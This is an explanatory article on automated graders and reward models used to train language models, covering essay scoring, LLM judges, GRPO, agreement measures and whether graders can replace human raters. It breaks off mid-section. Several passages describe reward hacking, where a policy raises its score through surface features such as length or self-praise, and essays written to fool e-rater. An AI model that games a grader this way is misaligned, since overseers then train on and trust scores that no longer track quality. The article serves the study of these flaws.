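# Automated graders as training signals: agreement with human raters, gaming by surface features, and whether they can replace people

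## How automated graders work and how they become a training signal

An automated grader is a program that scores a piece of text, or picks the better of two texts, in place of a person. The first such programs scored student essays in the 1960s. Language models now grade the answers of other language models, and developers use the scores both to compare finished models and to train new ones. Training on the scores makes a model produce high-scoring kinds of answers more often and low-scoring kinds less often. If the grader consistently makes the same error, training also shifts the model toward the answers that the error favors.

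Developers use automated graders because human raters are slow and expensive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the company DeepSeek-AI, describes a training run of 10,400 steps in which the model wrote 512 answers per step. That makes 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 44 years of full-time work. DeepSeek could avoid human raters in that run because the questions came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a simple program can compare the final answer with a key or run the code against test cases. Requests for advice, a summary or a short story have no answer key, which leaves open whether an automated score can replace a person's.

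### The kinds of grader

The oldest kind counts features of the text and combines the counts. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe one such program, which the Educational Testing Service runs in the United States. It uses ten features. Four are error rates (grammar, usage, mechanics and style), and two concern structure: how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan, and how long its parts are on average. The other four concern words: how rare they are, how many letters they have, and, in two versions, how closely they match the vocabulary of essays that people have already scored. The program expresses each feature as a distance from the average, $z_k$, multiplies it by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

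$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k z_k$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ give the scores the same mean and spread as a human rater's. A regression can find the weights that best predict human scores, or experts can set them by hand. This procedure is not reading, and Attali and Burstein describe the difference with two terms from Page and Petersen (1995). A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a human rater looks for, such as fluency, and a "prox" is the countable approximation that the program uses in its place.

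A reward model needs no list of features. It is a neural network, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, and developers fit it to pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The raters never have to place an answer on a scale. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their matches, turns their choices into numbers. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

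$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

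In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the formula assumes every answer has one fixed true value, each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve). They also point out that reward models learn from sparse data. When people vote on whole chatbots in a public arena, each chatbot appears in thousands of comparisons; in the case they cite, 130 models shared 1.7 million. An answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must later score answers that have never been compared. It can only do so by generalising from properties of the text, and the formula does not favour sound reasoning over, say, length if both predict the raters' choices.

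In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model instead of a person chooses the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1* on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. To guard against position bias, the developers had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, then averaged the verdicts. They kept only pairs with a clear margin. To guard against length bias, they made sure that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

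An LLM judge is a language model that receives instructions on how to grade. It can work without fitting, though some developers fine-tune it for grading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, links the method's rise to the cost of preference data and reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chat models. The prompt contains instructions to compare two answers impartially by helpfulness, accuracy, depth and some other criteria, then give a short explanation, then a verdict. It also includes an instruction not to let the length or order of the answers affect the result, though whether a model complies has to be tested.

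A judge can compare two answers, as in that prompt, or score one answer alone. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) calls these pairwise ranking and pointwise scoring. Eight answers need eight pointwise scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

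Developers can also give the judge a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a judge that decides whether the model's answer is better than a high-quality one written beforehand. With a rubric, the judge scores the answer against the list, and the score becomes a rubric-based reward. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer names the warning signs that call for a doctor. *RealMath-Eval* combines the two for students' mathematics, where the judge has a reference solution and must award partial credit for incomplete reasoning. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, healthcare and scientific assistance among the fields where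 developers now train models on rubric-based rewards.

Finally, a model can grade itself. In self-critique, it assesses its own answer, then either revises the answer or is trained with the assessment as its reward. DeepSeek came close to this, since the model that labelled the 66,000 pairs and the model trained on the resulting rewards were developed from the same base model.

### One training step

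The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy generates a group of answers to each question, with some randomness so that they differ. The grader scores each answer, and the training procedure compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the policy's parameters so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average answers less probable. In the DeepSeek run, each step covered 32 questions, with 16 answers per question.

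This method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it, PPO, required a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average instead. For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$, which sets the direction and strength of its push on the policy, is

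$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has eight answers, and the grader gives 1 to those it accepts and 0 to the others. If it accepts one, the mean is 0.125. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.875, so the standard deviation is √(0.875 / 7), or about 0.354. The accepted answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47.

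| Accepted answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.463 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

(Some versions divide by the full group size instead of one less. *expo* (2026) writes the formula that way, which turns 2.47 into 2.65 and 0.54 into 0.58. It also adds a small constant to the denominator, so that a group with identical scores gives zero and not a division by zero.)

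The only accepted answer in a group gets more than four times the push of one of six accepted answers. That is sensible if the grader is right, because a rare success on a hard question is worth learning from. But the formula uses only the scores, so if seven serious attempts fail and the grader mistakenly accepts empty text as the eighth, the empty text gets the full 2.47.

The policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same score, however many of them are wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes. A grader therefore has to distinguish between the answers the policy actually writes, not just be right on average.

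Left alone, the procedure would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd the text became. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, most often the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the resulting aim as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)\big] - \lambda \cdot \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

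Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the grader's score, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. To get the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, then average over the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy gives eight times as often as the reference model has a log ratio of ln 8, or about 2.1. With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.04, the penalty for that answer is 0.08 points of reward, and with a weight of 0.001 it is 0.002.

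Both weights have been used in practice, with a closely related form of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and presented the penalty as the standard remedy for over-optimising a reward model, which means raising its score past the point where the score still tracks quality. A year later the DeepSeek-R1 developers used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could still move a long way in stages. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set the weight to zero. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, even in good directions, because it doesn't measure quality.

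### Measuring agreement with people

Before anyone trains on a grader's scores, they usually check them against human ones. For scores on an ordered scale the customary measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, give a formula for it that simplifies to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{i,j}}$$

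$O_{i,j}$ is the number of essays to which the first rater gave score $i$ and the second gave score $j$. $E_{i,j}$ is the number expected if each rater kept its own overall mix of scores but assigned them independently of the other. The factor $(i-j)^2$ makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Ormerod and Kehat cite a QWK of 0.745 between human raters on ASAP 2.0, a public collection of about 24,700 student essays.

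The ten invented essays below are scored from 1 to 5. Grader A agrees with the human rater on all but a few essays. Grader B gives every essay a 3.

| Essay | Human rater | Grader A | Squared difference | Grader B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
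| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Average observed | | | 0.3 | | 1.2 |
| Average expected by chance | | | 2.1 | | 1.2 |
| **QWK** | | | **0.86** | | **0** |

The observed figure is the average of the ten squared differences. The chance figure is the average squared difference over all 100 pairings of a human score with a grader score. For Grader A, the observed figure is 0.3 and the chance figure is 2.1, so QWK is 1 − 0.3/2.1, or 0.86. Grader B gives every essay a 3, so its observed and chance figures are both 1.2. Its QWK is therefore 0, even though it is within one point of the human rater on eight of the ten essays.

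Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, rearrange the formula in a way that shows why this must happen. Their version is equivalent to

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(h,g)}{\text{var}(h) + \text{var}(g) + (\bar h - \bar g)^2}$$

where $h$ and $g$ are the human's and the grader's scores. A constant score does not vary with anything, so the numerator is zero whatever the constant. Plain accuracy can hide this. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), on essay scoring, gives the case of a grader that always awards the commonest mark: its accuracy can reach 60% or more while its kappa is 0.

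QWK's correction for chance becomes unreliable when nearly all scores are close together. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) encountered this problem with graduate students' essays, where the human raters and the language models both gave scores close to their own averages. The paper therefore also reported the share of scores within one point of each other. Using both measures is safer than relying on either alone.

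QWK is only loosely connected to a grader's effect in training. Grader B would be useless as a reward, because equal scores within a group give every response an advantage of zero. If Grader A took one point off every score, its QWK with the human rater would fall from 0.86 to 0.72, but training would not change, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the offset. QWK is also usually computed on texts written by people or older models, whereas the policy keeps writing new ones.

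### What a matching score leaves open

An automated grader's scores can match human raters' scores for bad reasons. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the concept to psychological tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Writing ability can't be observed directly either. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Cronbach and Meehl's original 1955 account had two core requirements: measures of the same quality should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). For example, a valid essay score should rise with a teacher's judgement of the student's writing, and it should not measure typing speed instead.

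Essay length is the standard example of an invalid score. Attali and Burstein report as a common finding that a program that measures only length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. They write, "Clearly, such a system is not valid", and want evidence beyond agreement on single essays, such as whether a score predicts the same student's result on a different essay. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, uses the same finding to criticize their own program, whose features in his view mostly count words and errors.

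A surface feature is a property of a text that can change without changing its quality, such as length, layout, rare words or a confident opening phrase. Gaming means using surface features to raise a grader's score without raising quality. Students could game essay-scoring programs long before language models could game reward models.

In training, the corresponding distinction is between the proxy reward and the gold reward. The proxy reward is the score that the grader gives and the procedure maximises. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that it stands in for. "Gold" promises too much, since nobody can observe true quality, and experimenters have to settle for something like human ratings or a more careful grader. Wang and colleagues write the relation as

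$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{gold reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when training raises the bias term while the gold reward stalls or falls. They make it visible by building a faulty grader on purpose. An ordinary LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, a second judge adds a bonus if the answer praises itself, and the policy trains on the sum. The experimenters can then watch the two parts separately and see when the total rises only because of the bonus. (Their stand-in for the gold reward is the first judge's score, so it has whatever biases that judge already had.)

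Unlike a student gaming a test, the policy can exploit a grader without intending to cheat or knowing anything about the grader. If some answers happen to contain a little self-praise and score slightly above their group, the next update makes self-praise slightly more common. Because of this risk, DeepSeek's developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

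### Three views

On one view, graders can replace human raters, because they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at a fraction of the cost. On another, graders score surface signs instead of quality, so that high agreement is misleading and training on their scores makes the fault worse. A third view holds that graders are useful but only beside a continuing supply of human ratings, which developers need in order to notice and correct the graders' errors. The three part on five questions:

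1. Are human ratings a sound yardstick? If raters are inconsistent or share a bias, a grader that matches them has inherited the problem, and one that departs from them may be the better judge.
2. Does the preference for long and heavily formatted answers come from the graders, or did they learn it from people?
3. How does training find a grader's flaws, and how quickly? A fault that affects one ordinary answer in a thousand might never matter, or it might be where the policy ends up.
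4. Do more accurate graders train better models? Developers mostly choose graders by how often they are right on a fixed set of test pairs, which is worth doing only if that figure predicts the outcome of training.
5. Can a model grade its own work, or does it overlook in its answers the same mistakes that it made in writing them?

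## The case that graders can replace human raters

Large writing tests have traditionally paid two people to score each essay, because a single reader's score depends too much on who the reader is. By 2000 the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, had replaced one of the two readers with a program. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, note that a program doesn't get tired or impatient, and that two copies of it virtually always give the same score. If its scores also agree with a human reader's as closely as a second reader's would, there is little reason to pay the second reader.

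If a language model's choices between answers match a person's as often as another person's do, its labels should also work as well as human labels for training.

### Essays

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade, which introduced the terms "trin" and "prox", at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page gives aptness of word choice as an example of a trin and the proportion of uncommon words as a prox for it. His immediate aim was to reproduce teachers' ratings, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced".

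For the first trial, clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards. At least four teachers had judged each essay, and the program measured thirty surface features, called proxes. The best single predictor was how much word length varied within the essay, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the teachers' judgements, compared with 0.51 for average word length. The number of commas (0.34) was a better predictor than the number of spelling errors (−0.21). A weighted sum of all thirty proxes correlated with the judgements at 0.71 and so accounted for about half of their variance.

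Page then fitted the weights on 138 essays and had the program score 138 others by different students. Four people also scored the second set. He printed the correlations between the five sets of scores under the title "Which one is the Computer?"

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| **B** | 0.51 | – | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| **C** | 0.51 | 0.53 | – | 0.48 | 0.49 |
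| **D** | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.48 | – | 0.59 |
| **E** | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 | – |

Each judge's average correlation with the other four was between 0.50 and 0.57, and Page wrote that for practical purposes the five were "indistinguishable from one another". The standard for agreement was low, though, since no two judges correlated above 0.61.

In a 1966 study by Page, a program predicted teachers' ratings of creativity about as well as their ratings of mechanics, though critics had expected a computer to fail at judging creativity. Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers per essay, and fitted the same thirty proxes to each trait. After an adjustment for the number of predictors, the program's correlation with the teachers was 0.66 for creativity and 0.64 for mechanics. The teachers' pooled ratings were less reliable for creativity (0.72) than for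 mechanics (0.85). Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates how well the program would match a perfectly reliable panel, and the results are 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. Page concluded that the difficulty with creativity came from the human ratings, not the program.

That conclusion depends on treating the teachers' disagreements as random noise. If most teachers mistook long words for creativity, a program that counted long words would get the same 0.78. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored word order.

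By the 1990s Page was working on essays from an examination that 33 American states used to license teachers. Education Week (1995) reported that the researchers had 1,314 essays with at least two human ratings each, and used 1,014 of them to tune the program. "The proxes do a good job, and we're getting closer", Page told the paper. Powers and colleagues cite results for this examination in which the median correlation was 0.65 between pairs of human readers and 0.72 between the program and a human reader.

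It may seem odd that a program could agree with people better than they agree with each other. Suppose that each reader's score is a shared consensus value plus a personal error, and that the errors are independent of one another and of the program. Then

$$r_{\text{program, reader}} = r_{\text{program, consensus}} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{reader, reader}}}$$

Two readers' scores correlate at 0.65, so a single reader correlates with the consensus at the square root of that, about 0.81. The program correlates with a single reader at 0.72, so its correlation with the consensus is 0.72 / 0.81, or about 0.89. It is closer to the consensus than one reader is because fitting it to many people's scores averages out their individual quirks. This is the best argument for replacement, and some of its supporters understate it. On this model, a program's correlation with a single reader can exceed 0.65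 and reach as high as 0.81, yet Attali and Burstein write that a "race" to exceed human agreement rates is theoretically impossible.

Their own program, e-rater V.2, replaced the dozens of mostly undisclosed proxes in earlier systems with ten features that a teacher could recognise.

| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage and mechanics (three features) | Rates of errors such as faulty agreement, wrong words and missing punctuation |
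| Style | Rate of faults such as repetitive words and very long or very short sentences |
| Organization | Shortfall from an introduction, three main points with support, and a conclusion |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are in general use |
| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Closest score level | Which of six score levels has essays with the most similar vocabulary |
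| Similarity to top essays | How closely the vocabulary matches that of the best essays |

The program finds grammatical errors by looking for pairs of adjacent words, or of parts of speech, that are much rarer than expected based on a large collection of edited text. It compares vocabulary by turning each essay into a list of word weights, with more weight for words that few other essays contain, and computing the cosine between that list and the list for each score level. A fourth main point does not raise the organization score.

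Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features independent of essay length by dividing error counts by the number of words. But they first added one to each count, because the statistics behave badly when many essays have no errors. An error-free essay of 100 words therefore has an error rate of 1/100, and one of 400 words has a rate of 1/400, so the longer essay looks cleaner.

Organization and development carried the most weight on average. The two features that depend on the essay's topic accounted for only 15%. Even on the GMAT task of criticising a flawed argument, where one would expect content to matter a lot, features unrelated to the topic made up more than 70% of the weight. Attali and Burstein took this to mean that the particular words add little once structure is measured well. It could equally mean that the program could not measure whether the criticism was right.

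They have better evidence than agreement on single essays. Almost 2,000 students had written two essays each, so they could check whether a score on one essay predicted the score on the other. The program's scores correlated at 0.59 across the two essays, and the average of two human readers' scores at 0.58. In other words, one program was as steady a measure of the student as two people. After correction for unreliability, the correlation between human and program scores was 0.97, which Attali and Burstein read as evidence that both measure nearly the same thing. (With those reliabilities, the uncorrected correlation would be about 0.57.)

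Comparisons with measures other than essay scores are less favourable. Powers and colleagues compared human and e-rater scores on an essay test for graduate school applicants with other signs of writing skill, such as success in courses that require writing. Both sets of scores correlated modestly with these signs, e-rater's somewhat more weakly than the human scores. They also cite a study of a different scoring program, whose scores correlated at 0.81 with a short test of the student's knowledge of the topic, against 0.70 for human scores. So automated scores can be less informative about the writer than human scores, but they aren't always.

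The claim that programs match human readers became widely known in 2012, when Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared the two in a study of the state of the art. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data do not support the claim. The study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and half the samples were one-paragraph responses rather than essays.

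### Chatbots

The argument returned when language models became good enough to compare each other's answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had six models answer 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions, before the follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time with ties excluded, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that LLM judges offer "a scalable and explainable way to approximate human preferences".

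The 85% leaves out the hardest cases. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and Zheng and colleagues counted a changed verdict as a tie. The 85% covers only the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person that remained after they removed ties of every kind, about 64% of the total. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models that wrote the answers, from around 70% when the two were close to nearly 100% when one was much better. This matters for training because all the answers in a group come from the same policy and are presumably closer in quality than answers from GPT-4 and a weak early model.

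Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when their votes differed from its verdict. The people called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The reasoning may have pointed out things they had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone who was right the first time, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

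Anthropic had already used a model's preferences in training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues first had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then used the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and they trained a reward model on these choices. The choices covered harmlessness, while people still provided the labels for helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that Bai and colleagues did not compare AI labels directly with human ones.

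Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison by training one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, one of the company's language models. They used each reward model to train a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 Large. The baseline policy had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Human evaluators ranked the policies' answers. For the harmlessness task, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many pairs of answers were equally safe.

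| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Labeller the same size as the policy, preferred to baseline | 68% | – |
| Direct scoring by a small model, preferred to baseline | 74% | 66% |

| | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
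| Harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between human and AI labels for summaries or helpful dialogue, and AI labels did better on harmlessness. They estimate that the AI labels were more than ten times cheaper. Combining the two kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work.

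Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the baseline, which might have swayed the evaluators, but both still beat it after Lee and colleagues controlled for length. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

This is better evidence than an agreement rate, because people judged the answers that came out of training. On summaries, the AI labels matched human labels 78% of the time, compared with 73–77% agreement between people in an earlier study. But Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which should be easier. On harmlessness, the best agreement rate was only about 72%, yet people found the policy trained on AI labels more harmless than the one trained on human labels, so its advantage didn't come from closely copying the human labels.

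The last two rows of the first table cover labellers no larger than the policy. The small labeller matched human preferences on summaries only 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but people still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline in 68% of comparisons, not significantly below the 71% for the large labeller. The direct version has no reward model. The small model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. For helpful dialogue, the policy started from the same model that gave the ratings, and the policy improved on that model with no new human labels and no help from a stronger model.

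### Whether the labels deserve the credit

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, question what causes such improvements. Many open models of the time first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage helped, but Sharma and colleagues ask whether it did so because preferences are a good signal or simply because GPT-4 was a stronger model than GPT-3.5.

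One study compared two ways of training a model on the same set of user prompts. In one, the model first learned to imitate example answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In the other, it imitated GPT-4's own answers to all of the prompts and used no preferences. Imitation alone matched or beat the two-stage method for every base model tested. Training on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate of most models that had learned from GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points, but it did not significantly improve models that had already learned from GPT-4.

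The test favored preference training because the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final answers, using the same prompt. Imitation still performed about as well. However, no person judged the answers, so the results show only how GPT-4 or Claude rated them.

Sharma and colleagues also undercut part of the economic argument. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is a large part of why developers collect human preferences. For a language model, comparing two long answers can take more compute than writing one, because it has to process both. A developer with access to a stronger model may do better to have it write answers than compare them. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending this conclusion to human feedback, where writing is the expensive part.

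Their explanation doesn't cover all of Lee and colleagues' results. When the labeller is the model that the policy started from, there is no stronger teacher whose answers the policy could have imitated instead. This makes these results the most interesting part of the case for AI labels, but they come from one model family and two tasks.

### From preferences to rubrics

AI labels have since become routine. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on them in 2025. A 2026 statistical review, which shares the title *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Lambert's textbook, treats them as a cheap stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. It lists as open questions how well the stand-in matches human judgement and how its bias affects what the policy learns. Lambert's textbook describes rubric-based rewards as the next use of the same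 methods, for tasks whose answers no program can check.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, a paper from Amazon and the Georgia Institute of Technology, show how far this can go. Their judge answers yes or no to one criterion at a time. Some criteria are global and apply to every question, such as safety and factual accuracy, and others are specific to the question. The reward is

$$R = 0.3 \cdot \frac{\sum_g w_g r_g}{\sum_g w_g} + 0.7 \cdot \frac{\sum_q w_q r_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

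where $g$ runs over the global criteria, $q$ runs over the question's own criteria, $r$ is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. Critical criteria for a question have weight 3 and optional ones weight 1. Suppose an answer meets all the global criteria, one of two critical criteria and both of two optional ones. Its reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × (5/8), or about 0.74. The missed critical criterion cost it 0.26.

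Language models also write the criteria. They compare a strong model's answer with the policy's answer and turn what the policy left out into criteria. Zhang and colleagues want each criterion to contain the knowledge the judge needs. For example, a judge can easily check whether an answer explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding. If the criterion only asks for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge has to know the science. The method also rewrites vague questions into specific scenarios, since nobody can write precise criteria for a request like "explain machine learning".

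Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of reward on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which an LLM judge compares models' answers.

| Training after imitation | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Reward model | 25.8 | 21.4 |
| Reward model with a penalty for length | 71.4 | 42.3 |
| Rubrics, original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Rubrics, rewritten questions | 76.5 | 58.9 |

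Rubrics alone did not help. With the original questions, the policy scored slightly worse than before. It improved with rewritten questions, and some of the improvement is visible without an LLM judge. On MuSR, a reasoning test with fixed answers, the score rose from 64.5 to 68.8 in a single run. However, the score fell from 84.0 to 82.3 on IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether answers follow formatting instructions.

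No human rating enters the reward in these experiments. Models wrote the reference answers and the criteria, and a model did the grading. Lee and colleagues had people judge the finished policies, but here models did most of that too. Lee and colleagues also cautioned that preferences from trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### What the argument assumes

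The agreement rates in this debate come from school essays, chatbot answers and summaries of Reddit posts, and hardly any of the writers were trying to please the particular grader that scored them. According to Attali and Burstein, Page and Petersen listed a "defensive" objection in 1995, that a program may succeed only with essays written in good faith and a playful or hostile student could fool it. The GMAT partly addressed this objection because a person also read every essay.

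Consistency stops being an advantage once a grader supplies the reward, because a policy can learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time. Tired human readers make different mistakes from one another, so a writer can't count on any particular one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the reward model wrote increasingly long answers until they exceeded the benchmark's limits, which is why it did so badly on the hard prompts.

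Lee and colleagues' human evaluations are the best evidence that a grader can still agree with people after a model has been trained on its scores, at least for one family of models on three tasks. An agreement rate measured before training can't establish this, because training shapes the model's texts to score well with the grader, and a grader that replaces human raters must still agree with them about those texts.

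## The case that graders score surface signs instead of quality

Critics build on the "defensive" objection, that a grader may work only on texts written in good faith. A grading program learns which features usually accompany good writing, so anyone who knows those features can include them without writing well. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to seeing a large library in someone's house. The owner is probably well read, but the owner or an interior decorator may have bought the books for show.

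High agreement with human raters doesn't answer this objection. When writers aren't trying to fool the grader, surface signs tend to accompany quality, so a grader that scores only those signs can still agree with people. Essay samples contain few writers who act in bad faith, and those few barely affect the average. Suppose one essay in a thousand is nonsense, and Grader A from the worked example of QWK overrates it by four points. The average squared difference rises by only about 0.016, and QWK falls from 0.86 to 0.85.

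*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a study by the Educational Testing Service (ETS) that illustrates the problem. The GRE is an entrance test for graduate schools, and ETS scored its essays with a version of e-rater that lacked the two features that depend on an essay's topic. On essays about a general issue, this version's scores correlated with a human reader's at 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full version and 0.74 for a second human reader. On essays criticising an argument, the correlations were 0.76 for this version, 0.79 for the full version and 0.79 for the second reader.

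ETS concluded that the human readers had not given much weight to content. The National Council of Teachers of English in the United States (NCTE, 2013) similarly criticises human scoring, arguing that people agree with the programs because they are trained to score like them, for example by not judging whether facts are accurate. A more innocent explanation is that students who organise an essay well mostly have something sensible to say too, so measuring content adds little to the prediction of readers' scores even if readers care about it a great deal. Correlations on ordinary essays can't distinguish between these explanations.

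### Writing to fool e-rater

Researchers can also test a grader on essays written to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers scored the same essays. According to NCTE, the readers' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater's scores were within one point of the readers' only 65% of the time.

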